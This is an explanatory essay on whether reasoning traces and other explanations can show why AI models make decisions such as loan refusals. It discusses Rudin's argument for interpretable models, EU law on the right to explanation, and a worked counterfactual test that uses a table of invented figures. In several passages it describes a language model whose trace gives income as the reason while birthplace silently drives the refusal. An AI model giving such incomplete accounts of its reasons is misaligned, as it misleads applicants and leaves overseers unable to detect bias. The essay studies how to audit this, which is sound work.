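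A person who relies on a model for a decision also needs to know what information the model did not use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to account for this themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. A reasoning trace would not reliably show what a model left out, because a model can use information that its trace never mentions.

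An applicant refused by a bank needs to know whether the bank had her details right, and whether something counted against her that shouldn't have. If the bank tells her that its model is right 97% of the time, she still can't tell whether her case is among the 3% it gets wrong. A true reason may not be enough either. If the bank refused her because of both her income and her place of birth but tells her only about her income, she won't know to object to the use of her place of birth, which is the objection most likely to succeed.

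The bank needs to know how the model will behave with future applicants. It can test the model on past cases or monitor its decisions in use, but Jacovi and colleagues point out that this evidence is reliable only if the test cases resemble future ones and have correct answers, conditions don't change much, and the measure matches what the bank wants from the model. The last requirement is especially hard to meet for fairness. Suppose 80% of applicants in one group would repay a loan, compared with 60% in another. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would have an error rate of zero for both groups, but would approve 80% of one and 60% of the other. The bank must decide whether it wants equal error rates or equal approval rates before it can test whether the model is fair.

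Staff impressions are a poor substitute for such tests, because people who expect a model to make the same choices they would may leave too many decisions to it.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, which are simple enough that people can follow the rules they actually use. The common alternative is to use a black box, a model that is too complicated to understand or kept secret by its owner, and add a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that if the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

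An explanation that predicts a black box well may still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. So an explanation can include a factor the system did not use, or leave out one it did.

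Rudin says that interpretable models are often as accurate as other models when the data consist of meaningful categories such as age and income, though many developers believe otherwise. One of her example models predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The extra factors also create more opportunities for mistakes. If each of 130 entries on a form has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

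Understanding a model can help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. The researchers made larger gains by interpreting the results, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated.

Critics of a general demand for explanations argue, often with examples from medicine, that tested reliability can be enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. According to these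 critics, when scientists know little about the causes of a disease, trials are better evidence than explanations, and choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand will harm patients. They would limit each system to the task on which it has proved accurate, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

The two sides draw different lessons from a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true of the patients in its data, but only because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. The developers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Critics reply that the network's prediction was right for patients who receive the usual treatment, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs treatment, a task nobody had tested it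 for.

The mistake would have been harder to find by testing than this reply implies. Past records would have confirmed the prediction, since the patients with asthma had already received intensive care. Someone would have had to suspect the problem to expose it, and a doctor who reads a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death will be suspicious at once. Rudin describes a similar case, in which a network had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which describes the equipment and not the patient. Such a network could do well in tests at one hospital and fail at another with different machines. A less accurate model may also lead to better treatment if doctors can tell when to overrule it.

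The critics' best answer to Rudin is that interpretable models aren't always as accurate. Her strongest evidence comes from data that fit into a table, and it is hard to imagine three rules replacing a model that reads medical notes. Rudin had not come across a high-stakes task that required a black box, but she allowed that one might exist. Her main proposal would ban a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well, and a weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternative is. Both would allow an opaque model that detects many more tumours than any interpretable one. A bank that uses a language model to assess income, debts and repayment history would have a much harder time justifying it under either proposal, because a simple scorecard may do the same job.

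A reasoning trace doesn't make a language model interpretable in Rudin's sense, because the model can use details of the application that its trace omits, whereas nothing outside her three rules can affect the prediction. A trace also can't replace a record of tested reliability, which is equally good evidence with or without a trace. Traces are more useful for deciding what to test. For example, if a model's traces kept mentioning the word "portable", a hospital would know to test the model on images from other machines.

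### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some rights to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2018, Rudin thought it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

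The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

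The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough for her to contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

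The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, had gone further, arguing that the person must be able to verify that there is a "causal link" between the criteria and the result. The judgment does not repeat this phrase, so it is unclear how much proof of an explanation's truth a person can demand.

A bank can't necessarily avoid these duties by having an employee make the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a language model's recommendations if the employee almost always follows them.

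The EU's AI Act adds a right to request an explanation when an organisation makes a decision using the output of a high-risk AI system, even if the decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

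It is unclear when this right takes effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the original date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026, however, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives their new date as 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it may already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, was postponed. The right will therefore probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027, though this is an inference from the Act's structure and a court could disagree.

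### Whether a trace could satisfy these duties

None of these articles mentions reasoning traces, and the court was considering a credit score, so applying the rules to a language model is a matter of interpretation. A raw trace of several thousand words would probably fail under the GDPR because it resembles the step-by-step description that the court rejected. A summary could be short and clear enough, but it would still have to describe the principles the model applied.

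Suppose a model refuses someone a loan partly because of her place of birth, but its trace mentions only her income. The court requires an explanation that lets her understand which of her personal data the model used. The trace omits her place of birth, so it probably would not satisfy Article 15 on its own. The bank could reasonably defend leaving out a factor that hardly ever matters, since any concise explanation omits something, but this defence is weak for a factor that can change the decision. The court also held that a system's complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining it.

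Article 86 may give the bank more latitude in what it explains. If an officer made the final decision, the bank could argue that his reasons were the main elements of that decision. But the bank must also explain the AI system's role, and that explanation would be misleading if it omitted a decisive influence on the system's recommendation.

The bank may not know that the applicant's place of birth influenced the model's decision. The large commercial developers give their customers at most a summary of the reasoning trace, and even the full trace may not mention the influence. To find out, the bank has to change the place of birth in the application and see whether the model's decision changes.

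### Testing a stated reason

Suppose the model's trace gives an applicant's income of €24,000 as the reason for refusing her a loan. Her application also lists a birthplace abroad, which the trace doesn't mention. The bank runs the application 200 times, each in a new conversation with the settings it uses for real customers. It then runs three altered versions 200 times each: one with her income raised to €36,000, one with her birthplace changed to the bank's own country, and one with both changes. The results in the table are invented.

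| Application | Refusals in 200 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 90% |
| Higher income | 110 | 55% |
| Birthplace in the bank's country | 120 | 60% |
| Both changes | 20 | 10% |

The stated reason is partly true. Raising her income reduced refusals by 35 percentage points, so the model's decision depended on her income. But changing her birthplace reduced refusals by 30 points, although the trace suggested her birthplace was irrelevant. Each difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

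Many runs are necessary because the model does not always give the same answer. Levy and colleagues ran each version of a question only ten times, which can be enough when training a program on thousands of questions. With ten runs per version, the margin of error for the effect of this woman's birthplace would be about 36 points, so the bank could not tell a large bias from chance.

The bank might now tell her that a higher income would have made approval more likely. That would be true, and the CJEU thought this kind of explanation might be sufficient. But with an income of €36,000, the model would still have refused her 55% of the time, compared with 10% for someone born in the bank's country. If the bank chooses which data to mention, an explanation of how different data would have affected the decision can omit a decisive factor, just as a trace can.

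The reasons in the new traces would also be worth reading. Suppose most refusals at the higher income cited her short time in her current job, which had been in the application from the beginning. The model might be producing whatever acceptable reason remained, or her short time in the job might really be causing the refusals. The bank could find out by running the application again with a longer time in the job.

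The model refuses her original application in 90 of every 100 runs, and in 60 of every 100 when only her birthplace is changed. So at least 30 of the 90 refusals would not have happened with the other birthplace, but the bank couldn't tell from these results whether the refusal she received on the day she applied was one of them.

The bank changed the income in the application, but that would not show that the sentence about income in the trace had any effect, because the model could have used the figure in the application without relying on what it wrote. To test the sentence, the bank would have to edit the trace and let the model continue from there.

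The effect of changing one detail can also be hard to interpret, because the new detail may conflict with the rest of the application. An income of €36,000 might look suspicious beside a job that usually pays €24,000, and a local birthplace might seem odd in an application that mentions a recent residence permit. The bank should therefore try several incomes and birthplaces, and change related details to match.

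If changing her birthplace had produced 178 refusals instead of 120, the bank would have found no clear sign of bias. But the margin of error would have been about 6 points, so a true effect of up to 7 points would still be possible. Her surname or address might also affect the decision, and the test can't detect the effect of a detail that nobody thought to vary. If the bank finds a bias and removes birthplaces from all applications, it will have to repeat the test, because other details may reveal where an applicant was born.

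The result for one application is also weak evidence about the next. The bank would need to repeat the comparison with hundreds of other applications to estimate how birthplace affects applicants in general, and again whenever the developer changed the model. Even a model that ignored birthplace might be bad at predicting who will repay. To test its predictions, the bank needs repayment records, including some from people the model would have refused.

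An applicant usually can't run such a test herself, because she has no access to the bank's model or instructions. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert thought the woman should receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, to check whether Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was accurate. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that objects to disclosing other people's data must give the data to a court or regulator instead. The same arrangement could let a regulator run the loan test without showing customers the bank's instructions.
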